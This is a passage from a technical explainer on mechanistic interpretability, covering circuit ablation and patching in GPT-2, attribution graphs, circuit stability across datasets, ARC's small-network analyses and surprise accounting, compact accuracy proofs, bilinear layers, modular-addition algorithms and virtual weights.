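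The researchers used the circuit to predict a weakness. If the network finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the network rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure fell to 0.4%, so the extra sentence did not cause the errors by itself. The circuit was more useful than a label that only summarises old recordings, because it led the researchers to a new kind of input. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the network processes them.

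The circuit also covers only attention heads. GPT-2's other main parts are its MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, and the study left these running. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all of these layers together made the network unable to do the task.

### States the network never reaches

An intervention can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Suppose a component outputs +1 when the repeated name comes first and −1 when it comes second. If both orders are equally common, its average output is 0, so replacing the output with its average gives later layers a value they never otherwise receive. We learn how the altered network responds, but we may not learn much about the original.

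This problem is harder to notice when researchers patch a direction instead of a whole component. They have good reason to try, because features usually correspond to directions. If b is the activation in the current run, a is the activation from the other run, and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

b + (a · v − b · v) v

so only the part along v changes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead, using a network small enough to work through by hand. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers and then an output:

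h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Here h₃ carries the signal. Changing h₁ has no effect on the output. Changing h₂ would have an effect, but h₂ is always zero.

The hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1) when x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) when x = 5. If we patch the second run into the first along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. We would expect this output if the direction carried the input, but the direction doesn't involve h₃. The patch worked because h₁ differed between the runs and the patch added half of that difference to h₂, giving h₂ a value it never has on any input.

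Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, in an MLP layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They used an optimiser to find a direction that would make the network behave as if the two names had swapped places. Patching this one direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average, whereas patching all of the layer's activations raised it by 8%. The layer has 3,072 hidden activations, which its output weights compress into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the rest of the network. When the researchers removed the part of their direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

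They don't reject patching directions altogether. Patching another direction, in the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output), reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to put the wrong name ahead on average. After the same removal, patching it still reduced the difference by 127.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that h₃, the unit that plainly carries the signal in the small network, also fails the removal test. Patching h₃ moves the output from 1 to 5, but only to 1.8 after the removal. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because patching the MLP direction changed which name scored higher in only 4.2% of cases, whereas patches in one of their own studies of another model produced the predicted answer about 85% of the time.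 Makelov and colleagues had already argued that the average shift is the better measure, because several components often share a task and three shifts of this size would reliably change the answer.

The reply is right about the removal test, and the original paper acknowledges that the roles of the three units depend on the choice of axes. But the comparison with the whole layer doesn't rely on that test. If the layer normally passed on the position of the names, swapping all its activations should have had some effect in the right direction. The layer may contain two signals that cancel each other out, and the patch may have changed only one. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible as a general explanation, whereas Wu, Geiger and colleagues would consider it a real discovery about the network. Either way, a successful patch along one direction doesn't show that the layer contributes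 to the answer in an ordinary run.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for charting the steps behind a single answer, using features as the parts instead of whole heads. Researchers first train a substitute for the network's MLP layers, made of features that are mostly inactive on any one input. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024, they used up to 30 million features. On a smaller 18-layer model, the version with substitute layers agreed with the original about the most likely next word on half of the test prompts.

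That isn't close enough for studying the original, so for each prompt they make two adjustments. They hold the attention patterns fixed at the values from the original run, and they add error terms for whatever the substitute gets wrong. On that one prompt, the adjusted version then matches the original exactly. It is also much simpler, because each feature's input is just a sum of contributions from earlier features, words and error terms. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

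A = a_s × w_st

where a_s is the activation of s on this prompt, and w_st is the strength of the connection, which comes from multiplying the weights along the paths between them.

Attribution graphs therefore mix the simulation-based and introspective approaches. The activation comes from running the network, and the connection comes largely from fixed weights, although any path through an attention head also depends on where that head attended on this prompt. If s has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to t, it contributes 1.5 to t. The graph leaves s out on prompts where it is inactive, because it contributes nothing.

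The graph describes the substitute model, so researchers test it by changing features in the original model. In Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues' *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, though it also uses a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

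Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and they say that even in these cases the findings cover only a small fraction of what the model does. Outside researchers can now try the method on popular open models using the tools from Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

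The largest omission is attention. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, a graph can show what information moved between two words but not why it came from that particular word. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that attention selected that word because it had followed "Aunt". The older work on attention heads explained this step better, since the induction heads in the indirect-object circuit match repeated words.

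The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a model may give an answer because something has suppressed a feature for declining to answer. Error terms can also make up most of a graph's content at some words, as they did when the researchers gave Claude a request for malware in scrambled spelling. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was error, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

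Checks against the original model gave mixed results. A graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. But when the researchers made the same change in the original model and in the adjusted substitute, the results were similar one layer later and diverged over further layers. The interventions also tend to be drastic. To suppress a feature, the team often sets it to the negative of its usual value, even though these features never fall below zero in a normal run.

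### How far a circuit depends on the inputs

Testing every connection in a network by patching takes two runs per connection for each pair of prompts. Automated methods usually estimate the effects instead. Edge attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the measure m, such as the logit difference:

effect ≈ (a_other − a) · ∂m/∂a

The program can score every connection with two ordinary runs, one on each input, and one backward pass to calculate gradients. A popular refinement averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs. The program then averages each connection's scores over a dataset and builds the circuit from the highest-scoring connections.

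In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested whether these methods find the same circuit when the dataset is resampled. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, on three tasks: identifying indirect objects, subject–verb agreement, and completing a date range with a later year. For each combination of model and task, they made 100 new datasets by drawing examples from the original with replacement, so a typical dataset contained about 63% of the original examples, some more than once. They found a circuit for each dataset and measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either.

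| What changed | Average overlap | Share of inputs where circuit and network disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled examples | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Reworded prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

An overlap of 0.561 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. Oddly, resampling changed the circuits more than rewording did. This may be partly because the researchers didn't reword the subject–verb task, so the rows average over different sets of tasks.

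Some of the instability comes from the network itself. When the team calculated the effects exactly for GPT-2 small, the effect of a typical connection still varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With the gradient estimate, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

The method's settings mattered even more. On the date task with the instruction-tuned Llama, two versions of the same method, which differed in how they combined scores and what they patched in, produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections with only three in common. Both circuits disagreed with the full network on about a fifth of inputs, so neither was clearly more faithful. Overlap was just as poor for indirect objects in that model, as low as 0.071, but this result is less informative because the circuits themselves were poor. They had at most 12 connections and disagreed with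 the network on at least 69% of inputs.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They also note that their measure counts every connection equally, so it might miss a stable core when less important connections vary between resamples.

Better estimates can remove some of this variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) weights each gradient by how far the activation moved at that step. With prompts from a single template, the resulting circuits overlapped at least as much as those from the older method, and often more.

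Wu, Tonin and Cevher don't think better estimates can solve the problem of wording. When they found a separate circuit for each prompt in the subject–verb task, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups according to the template, and the groups shared almost no connections. In one case, a patch based on a circuit from another sentence made singular verbs more likely when it should have made plural verbs more likely. They conclude that researchers can't reliably predict what changing a circuit will do on templates they haven't tried. The small overlap between templates is hard to reconcile with the high overlap for reworded prompts in the table, but Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets, which could blend several circuits into one.

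More formal methods have the same limit. A researcher can propose an algorithm that the network might implement, swap activations between runs, and count how often the output matches the algorithm's prediction. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that researchers do this on randomly sampled inputs, because trying every combination is usually impractical.

If a unit fires only when all ten of its inputs are 1, ablating it on a hundred random inputs will probably change nothing, because it will already have been at zero. A researcher could instead set the unit to 0.5 and watch what the later layers do, which no recording of those hundred runs would reveal. The researcher would learn what the unit can cause on those inputs, but not that ten ones make it fire.

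## Reading all the weights of very small networks

If researchers could account for every weight in a network, they wouldn't have to worry about untested inputs. A few groups have attempted this on networks small enough to make it plausible. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. In the smallest case ARC works through, the list has two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one.

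### A network with ten weights

This network is recurrent, meaning that it takes in its numbers one at a time and updates a small memory after each. The memory h consists of two neurons, which both start at zero. For each number n, the network computes

h ← ReLU(W h + u n)

and after the last number it computes a score for each position:

scores = V h

Its answer is the position with the higher score. The ten weights are the two in u, the four in W and the four in V.

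Networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function. ReLU(cz) equals c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, so a researcher can halve the weights leading into a neuron and double those leading out of it without changing any output. ARC rescales the neurons this way so that the two input weights become 1 and −1. The other eight weights then have a simple pattern.

| | From neuron 1 | From neuron 2 |
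|---|---|---|
| To neuron 1 | Between −1 and 0 | 1 or more |
| To neuron 2 | 1 or more | Between −1 and 0 |
| To the score for position 1 | Positive | Negative |
| To the score for position 2 | Negative | Positive |

ARC also built a simpler, idealised version by hand, with every weight set to 1 or −1. Given 3 and then 5, its neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number, then ReLU(−3 + 5) = 2 and ReLU(3 − 5) = 0 after the second. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks position 1, where the 3 was. For any x followed by y, the neurons end at ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y), so this version is always right.

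The trained network is slightly off. When x is positive, its neurons end at

neuron 1 = ReLU(y − αx)

neuron 2 = ReLU(βx − y)

where α is at most 1 and β is at least 1. This leaves three cases:

- If y is greater than βx, only neuron 1 is active, and the network picks position 1. This is correct, because x is the smaller number.
- If y is less than αx, only neuron 2 is active, and the network picks position 2, which is also correct.
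- If y is in between, both neurons are active. The score for position 2 minus the score for position 1 is then ax − by, where a and b are positive numbers calculated from the weights.

The same three cases arise when x is negative, with the neurons' roles exchanged. The plane of inputs therefore divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, and the network is linear in each. It can make mistakes only in the two wedges where both neurons are active. There it changes its answer at the line ax = by, when it should change at x = y. ARC found from the weights that a and b are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048.

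The error rate follows from geometry. ARC assumes that x and y are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the point (x, y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The network is wrong only in the sliver between the two lines. At 45 degrees, changing a line's slope by 1/2,048 turns it by half that many radians. There are two slivers, one on each side of the origin, so together they take up 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π:

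1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000

This figure can be calculated without running the network. ARC ran the network afterwards as a check, and the measured error rate was very close to the calculated one.

ARC notes that sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to do as well. By the 3/p rule, it takes about 39,000 random pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. Measuring the error rate to within a tenth of its value would take about 1.3 million pairs.

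### Counting the unexplained bits

It is hard to say when an explanation like this is complete. ARC's proposed test is "surprise accounting", which Jacob Hilton set out in 2024 in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The idea is to count how many coincidences remain once the explanation is in hand:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

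The sum is measured in bits. A check that had a 1 in 2 chance of coming out as it did counts as 1 bit, and one with a 1 in 2,048 chance counts as 11. The left term covers patterns that the researcher noticed but can't explain. The right term covers whatever would still look like luck to someone who knew those patterns.

Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs. It feeds the same inputs to a top half and a bottom half, combines their outputs with a final gate, and outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

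| What the researcher has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR, which is TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

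The last row comes from noticing that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE. The row above it barely improves the total but is needed to reach the last one.

A researcher fully understands a network, by this standard, when the total is no greater than the amount of optimisation that went into selecting the network, also in bits. For the ten-weight network, ARC counts 14 bits for the signs of the weights and the sizes of the four in W. It adds 4 bits for comparing coefficients in the four error-free regions and 22 for the near-equality of a and b in the other two, which makes about 40. (The four comparisons actually follow from the sizes of the weights in W, so 36 would also be defensible.)

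ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation, because training probably had to push a and b together to get the error rate so low. This guess is reasonable, but nobody has measured how many bits of optimisation training applied. The test is more useful for ruling explanations out. Checking a network region by region works for six regions, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the checks would soon take more bits than the weights contain.

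### Larger networks for the same task

The network with three numbers and four neurons has 32 weights and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers again went through the linear regions, but used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking each one separately. They produced two estimates of the accuracy, one requiring less computation than the other, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They believe they understand this network more or less fully, though they are less sure of this than they are for the ten-weight network. They also used what they learned to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

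With ten numbers and sixteen neurons, the network has 432 weights and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC has put substantial effort into it and does not understand it. There are too many regions to check, so the researchers looked for neurons with a recognisable job, and they found a few. After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 have almost no incoming connections from the rest, and approximately follow these rules:

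neuron 2 ← ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

neuron 4 ← ReLU(newest number − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

Given 3, 1 and 5, the pair holds (0, 3), then (3, 0), then (3, 2). The pair's sum is always the largest number so far, or zero if all the numbers have been negative. Neuron 7 subtracts the newest number from this maximum. Neurons 6 and 1 do nearly the same, but the maximum they use leaves out one recent number. These "leave-one-out" maximums help with this task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number.

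The analysis stalls after these five neurons for three reasons. First, most of the other eleven have many substantial connections, so the researchers can't study them a few at a time. Second, ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 neurons, and most of the trained network's 16 have no known counterpart in it. Third, each approximation in the explanation introduces an error that the researchers haven't tracked, and these errors matter more for the more complicated neurons. The partial explanation therefore doesn't provide an estimate of how often the network is right.

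Keane, a reader outside ARC who took up its challenge, used both the recurrent weights and the network's behaviour to sort the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons". Keane agreed that neuron 7 compares numbers with the running maximum, but thought there was more to understand. Even a complete description of this kind would fall short of ARC's standard if it relied on patterns observed by running the network.

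A laptop can estimate the network's accuracy by sampling in well under a second. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, and 10,000 runs measure the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC says that matching sampling by calculating from the weights would be a major breakthrough, and it conjectures that this is possible in general.

### Multiplying out the attention matrices

Size is less of an obstacle when a network has few non-linear steps. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied transformers with attention heads but no MLP layers. In a one-layer model of this kind, the only non-linear step that matters is the softmax, which turns a head's raw attention scores into weights that add up to 1. The rest is matrix multiplication, so a researcher can multiply the matrices together in advance.

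For each head, this gives two large tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E

W_U W_OV W_E

Here W_E turns tokens into vectors, W_U turns vectors into scores for the next token, and W_QK and W_OV belong to the head. The QK circuit, the table on the first line, gives the raw score for attending from one token to another. The OV circuit, the table on the second line, shows which next tokens become more likely if the head attends to a given token. The entries in both tables refer directly to words, unlike the original weights.

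Together, the tables give what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns like "keep … in → mind". If "keep" appeared earlier and the current word is "in", the head makes "mind" more likely. They found these patterns by looking for large entries in the tables, without running the network on any text. Understanding them took some knowledge of the world. A pattern linking "Israel" and "K" to "nes" makes sense only to someone who has heard of the Knesset, and Elhage and colleagues suggest typing such patterns into a search engine.

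The tables also explain some odd mistakes. A head that has learned "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because one table determines where the head attends and the other what it predicts, and neither contains all three words. Someone testing the model from outside would have little reason to try the incorrect phrases.

Each table has about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so Elhage and colleagues looked for ways to summarise them. Mostly positive eigenvalues in a head's OV circuit are one sign that the head copies tokens. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the scores of those same tokens. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying. The researchers warn that the measure isn't proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower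 the scores of some tokens when the head attends to them.

Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of one-layer models to understanding a huge linear regression, in that the algorithm is clear but there are too many numbers to hold in one's head. The models are a little harder to understand than this suggests, because the softmax makes the attention a token gets depend on the other tokens' scores. Suppose "keep" has a raw score of 2 and the only other token has a score of 0. "Keep" then gets 88% of the attention. If the text also contains a token with a score of 5, its share falls to about 5% and the skip-trigram nearly disappears. They mention this dependence in an aside. A single entry in the tables therefore doesn't settle what the head will do, and the effect in practice depends on which tokens tend to occur together.

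"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" studies two-layer models by alternating between reading the weights and running the model. To find heads that work together, it multiplies the output matrix of each head in the earlier layer by the input matrices of each head in the later layer. A large product means that the later head reads from directions the earlier one writes to. Only one earlier head stands out, and it attends mainly to the previous token. The paper then displays attention patterns on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. These suggest that the later heads working with it are induction heads, which look for an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

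To check this, the researchers ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary language statistics don't help, and the heads still found the repeats. They also confirmed from the weights that these heads had the strongly positive eigenvalues that matching and copying require. The random-token test was a useful safeguard, because the chart of which heads work together later turned out to contain errors from a bug in their matrix software.

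### Proofs of accuracy

ARC funded a project to turn this kind of reading into mathematical proof. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer, one-head transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has about 8,300 weights and no MLP layer, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

The researchers formed their hypothesis by examining the QK and OV circuits. Attention increases by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in the size of a number, and the head copies whatever it attends to. A standard decomposition splits the QK circuit into simple patterns ranked by strength, and the strongest pattern, "attend to bigger numbers", was about 620 times as strong as the next. The researchers then tested the hypothesis by running the models. For example, they removed the part of the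 attention score that depends on the order of the numbers, and accuracy hardly changed (99.93% against 99.92%).

Each proof has two parts. The first is a written argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of such a model, whatever its weights. The second is the result of that calculation for a particular model. In the simplest proof, the calculation runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and counts the correct answers. This requires no understanding of how the model works and would be infeasible for a larger model.

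Another proof needs less computation because attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right whenever the smaller numbers before the last position are all the same, it is also right when they are mixed. To cover 50, 12, 31, 7, for example, it is enough to check the sequences that use only 50, 7 and 12, and those that use only 50, 7 and 31. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size rather than its fourth power. Other proofs need even less computation because they check only pairs of numbers at a time and assume the worst case for the rest, or replace matrices with their strongest pattern.

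| Method of proof | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, with simplified matrices | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with cruder limits on the error | 4 million | 0.0003% |

Most of the reduction in computation comes between the top two rows, where the work falls by a factor of about four million and the proved accuracy falls by less than five percentage points. After that, shorter proofs give much weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same length, the proved accuracy also tended to be higher for models whose QK circuit was closer to a single pattern, meaning that the interpretation was more accurate. This suggests that a proof can be used to measure how well an interpretation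 fits.

The bounds weaken because a proof must hold even if every small error points in the worst direction. If a hundred independent errors are each +1 or −1, their total is typically about 10, but a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they separately simplified three of the matrices that make up the QK circuit. The limit they could prove on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate.

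Sampling is better if someone only wants to know the accuracy, since 10,000 random sequences would measure it to within about 0.03 percentage points. The proofs give a guarantee that doesn't depend on a random sample, but the researchers say they learned nothing qualitatively new about the models from the proofs. They also couldn't find a much shorter way to handle the OV circuit.

ARC concluded from this work that provable guarantees won't scale to large networks. It prefers to estimate the errors instead of assuming the worst about them. Gabriel Wu did this for a model of the same kind in *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024). He estimated the average probability the model gives to the right answer when all the numbers are different. According to ARC, the estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are, though they aren't guaranteed.

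### Layers designed to be easier to read

Leaving out the MLP layers makes the mathematics easier, but they hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer. Their non-linear functions are what make it hard to trace a path from input to output. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, replaced them with bilinear layers, which multiply two linear functions of the input together, element by element:

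g(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Bx)

Any output of such a layer is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. A researcher can collect these weights in a symmetric matrix Q and split it into eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ:

output = xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

For example, the product x₁x₂ equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². Each square depends on a single direction in the input space, so a researcher can study the directions one at a time. The decomposed layer gives exactly the same output as the original for every input.

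Pearce and colleagues trained a network with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues for each digit were large enough to matter, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Because the network is shallow, each eigenvector can be displayed as an image. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in different positions, and the next two respond to the lower part.

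The researchers formed these hypotheses entirely from the weights, then ran the networks to measure how much accuracy depended on the top eigenvectors. They also used the eigenvectors to calculate, without any forward passes, faint patterns that should make the network misclassify other digits as, say, a 3. Adding these patterns to test images reduced accuracy much more than adding scrambled versions did. The eigenvectors of a network trained without safeguards against overfitting showed that it relied on pixels at the edge of the image, which are almost always blank. A pattern confined to those pixels was enough to make it misclassify images.

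Pearce and colleagues also tried a puzzle from an interpretability contest, in which a network labels digits by their similarity to a hidden target image or to its negative. Others had solved the puzzle on the original network with a mixture of methods and some knowledge of the data. Pearce and colleagues' method doesn't work on that network, so they trained their own bilinear network on the same task. They recovered the rule from its weights, and one eigenvector looked like the target.

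The main limitation is that the method does not apply to existing networks with ordinary MLP layers, although Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers perform about as well for the same training time. The method also becomes harder to use as networks get deeper. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, notes that the number of eigenvectors for the lowest layer grows exponentially with the number of layers. It gives the count as the layer's width raised to the power of the depth, so at a width of 512 there would be about 262,000 eigenvectors for two layers and 134 million for three. For deeper language models, Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from sparse dictionaries, so the analysis again depends on recorded activations.

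### Modular addition

Researchers have also explained a small network with an ordinary ReLU layer in great detail, but they ran it throughout their analysis. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. This is like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 gives 1, but with 113 hours instead of 12. The network has over 200,000 weights but only 113² = 12,769 possible inputs.

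The network represents each number a as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines the points for a and b using the school identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. The score for each possible answer c is a sum of terms of the form

cos(w(a + b − c))

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. But with a single circle, some wrong answer would score about 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles with different values of k, and a wrong answer with a high score on one circle gets low scores on others.

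Nanda and colleagues found some of their evidence in the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, to the weights that represent the input numbers. Only six frequencies were at all strong, and later parts of the network used five of them. The matrix that turns neurons into answers consisted almost entirely of waves at those five frequencies, with a remainder under 0.55% of its size.

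The rest of the evidence came from running the network on every pair of numbers. Attention and neuron activations repeated at regular intervals as the inputs changed, which was an early clue to the algorithm. A formula with a single frequency accounted for at least 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%.

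These runs cover every possible input, so there are no untested cases where the network might behave differently. Such complete testing is never possible for a trained language model, but it makes modular addition a good task for studying what each kind of evidence contributes.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, show why it would have been risky to stop at the input weights. They trained similar networks to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at a constant. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles, but the networks with constant attention used a different algorithm. They take the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and work out the answer from its direction, which gives the scores

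|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish the two sums. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza algorithm, because each answer corresponds to a pair of slices, and they call Nanda and colleagues' version the Clock. The Pizza network needs several circles because each one fails on some pairs of inputs. It was right 32.8% of the time when they left it one circle and 91.4% when they left it three.

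"The Clock and the Pizza" distinguished Pizza networks from Clock networks mainly by running them. In the Pizza network, the score for the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for 75%. The paper also compared how the scores responded to small changes in each of the two inputs. The responses to the two inputs were almost identical in the Pizza network (a similarity of 0.99) and quite different in the Clock network (0.33).

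These can count as two algorithms or one, depending on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out a single, more abstract algorithm.

Networks trained on modular multiplication were harder to read, because the same Fourier transform showed a mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of transform. Multiplication becomes addition if we replace each non-zero number with its discrete logarithm, the exponent to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3²⁺³ = 3⁵, which is 5. With a transform suited to multiplication, the input weights again contain only a few frequencies, and the neurons fall into clear groups.

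## Reading the weights of language models

Language models have millions or billions of weights and a non-linear step in every layer, so nobody can check them region by region or multiply everything out in advance. Researchers who want to read a model's weights usually start by rewriting them as connections between parts that a person can name.

### Why single weights are hard to interpret

Many different sets of weights compute the same function. An MLP layer adds up the contributions of its neurons, so swapping two neurons, along with their connections, doesn't change the layer's output. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, which can be ordered in about 10⁹³⁸¹ ways. Rescaling a ReLU neuron, as ARC did to simplify its ten-weight network, also preserves the function but changes the values of the weights. A weight may therefore be large only because of the scale training happened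 to produce.

The residual stream causes a similar problem. Suppose one layer writes a vector d to the stream and a later layer reads it by taking the dot product with a vector e. We can replace every d with Md and every e with (M⁻¹)ᵀe, where M is any invertible matrix, and the result is the same:

(M⁻¹)ᵀe · Md = eᵀM⁻¹Md = e · d

Every number in both layers may have changed, but the network behaves as before. Normalisation steps in most real models restrict the choice of M but still allow many rotations.

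Superposition and the non-linear steps make weights even harder to interpret. In superposition, features overlap, so a single entry in a weight matrix contributes to many of them. A weight leading into a ReLU neuron has no effect when the input leaves the neuron switched off, and attention determines for each text which words supply the information that a weight acts on.

### Virtual weights

The dot product e · d in the equation above doesn't depend on M, so it is better to read it than the entries of e or d. If d is the direction that one feature writes and e is the direction that a later feature reads, their dot product is the virtual weight between the two features.

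To get features with clear reading and writing directions, researchers usually train transcoders. A transcoder works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it takes the input x of an MLP layer and imitates the layer's output:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Only a few entries of z are active on any one input. Each feature reads from the direction given by its row of the encoder matrix W_enc and writes to the direction given by its column of the decoder matrix W_dec. Transcoders are trained on recorded activations, so an analysis of their weights already depends on the inputs that produced those activations.

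When an earlier feature s has activation a_s, it adds a_s d_s to the residual stream, where d_s is its decoder column. A later feature t reads the stream with its encoder row e_t. If the signal passes through other linear steps on the way, such as the part of an attention head that copies information, we multiply by their matrices too. With M for the product of those matrices, s contributes

a_s × (e_tᵀ M d_s)

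to t. The part in brackets is the virtual weight. For the direct path, M is the identity matrix and the virtual weight is simply e_t · d_s. For a path through attention, the contribution also depends on how much attention the head pays to the earlier word.

In a simple example, the residual stream has only two numbers, and three earlier features write to it. "Texas" writes (1, 0), "French text" writes (0, 1) and "semicolon" writes (0.6, 0.8). A later feature that promotes the word "Austin" reads with (1, 0) and fires when its total input is above 0.7. An attention head also copies the first number at half strength and drops the second.

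| Earlier feature | Direct virtual weight to "Austin" | Virtual weight through the head |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0.5 |
| French text | 0 | 0 |
| Semicolon | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The semicolon has nothing to do with Austin. Its virtual weight of 0.6 exists because three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to one another. If the semicolon feature has an activation of 1, it contributes 0.6, which is too little to make the "Austin" feature fire, but at an activation of 2 it contributes 1.2 and the "Austin" feature fires by mistake. The 0.6 is an interference weight, and nothing in the table distinguishes it from a weak but useful connection.

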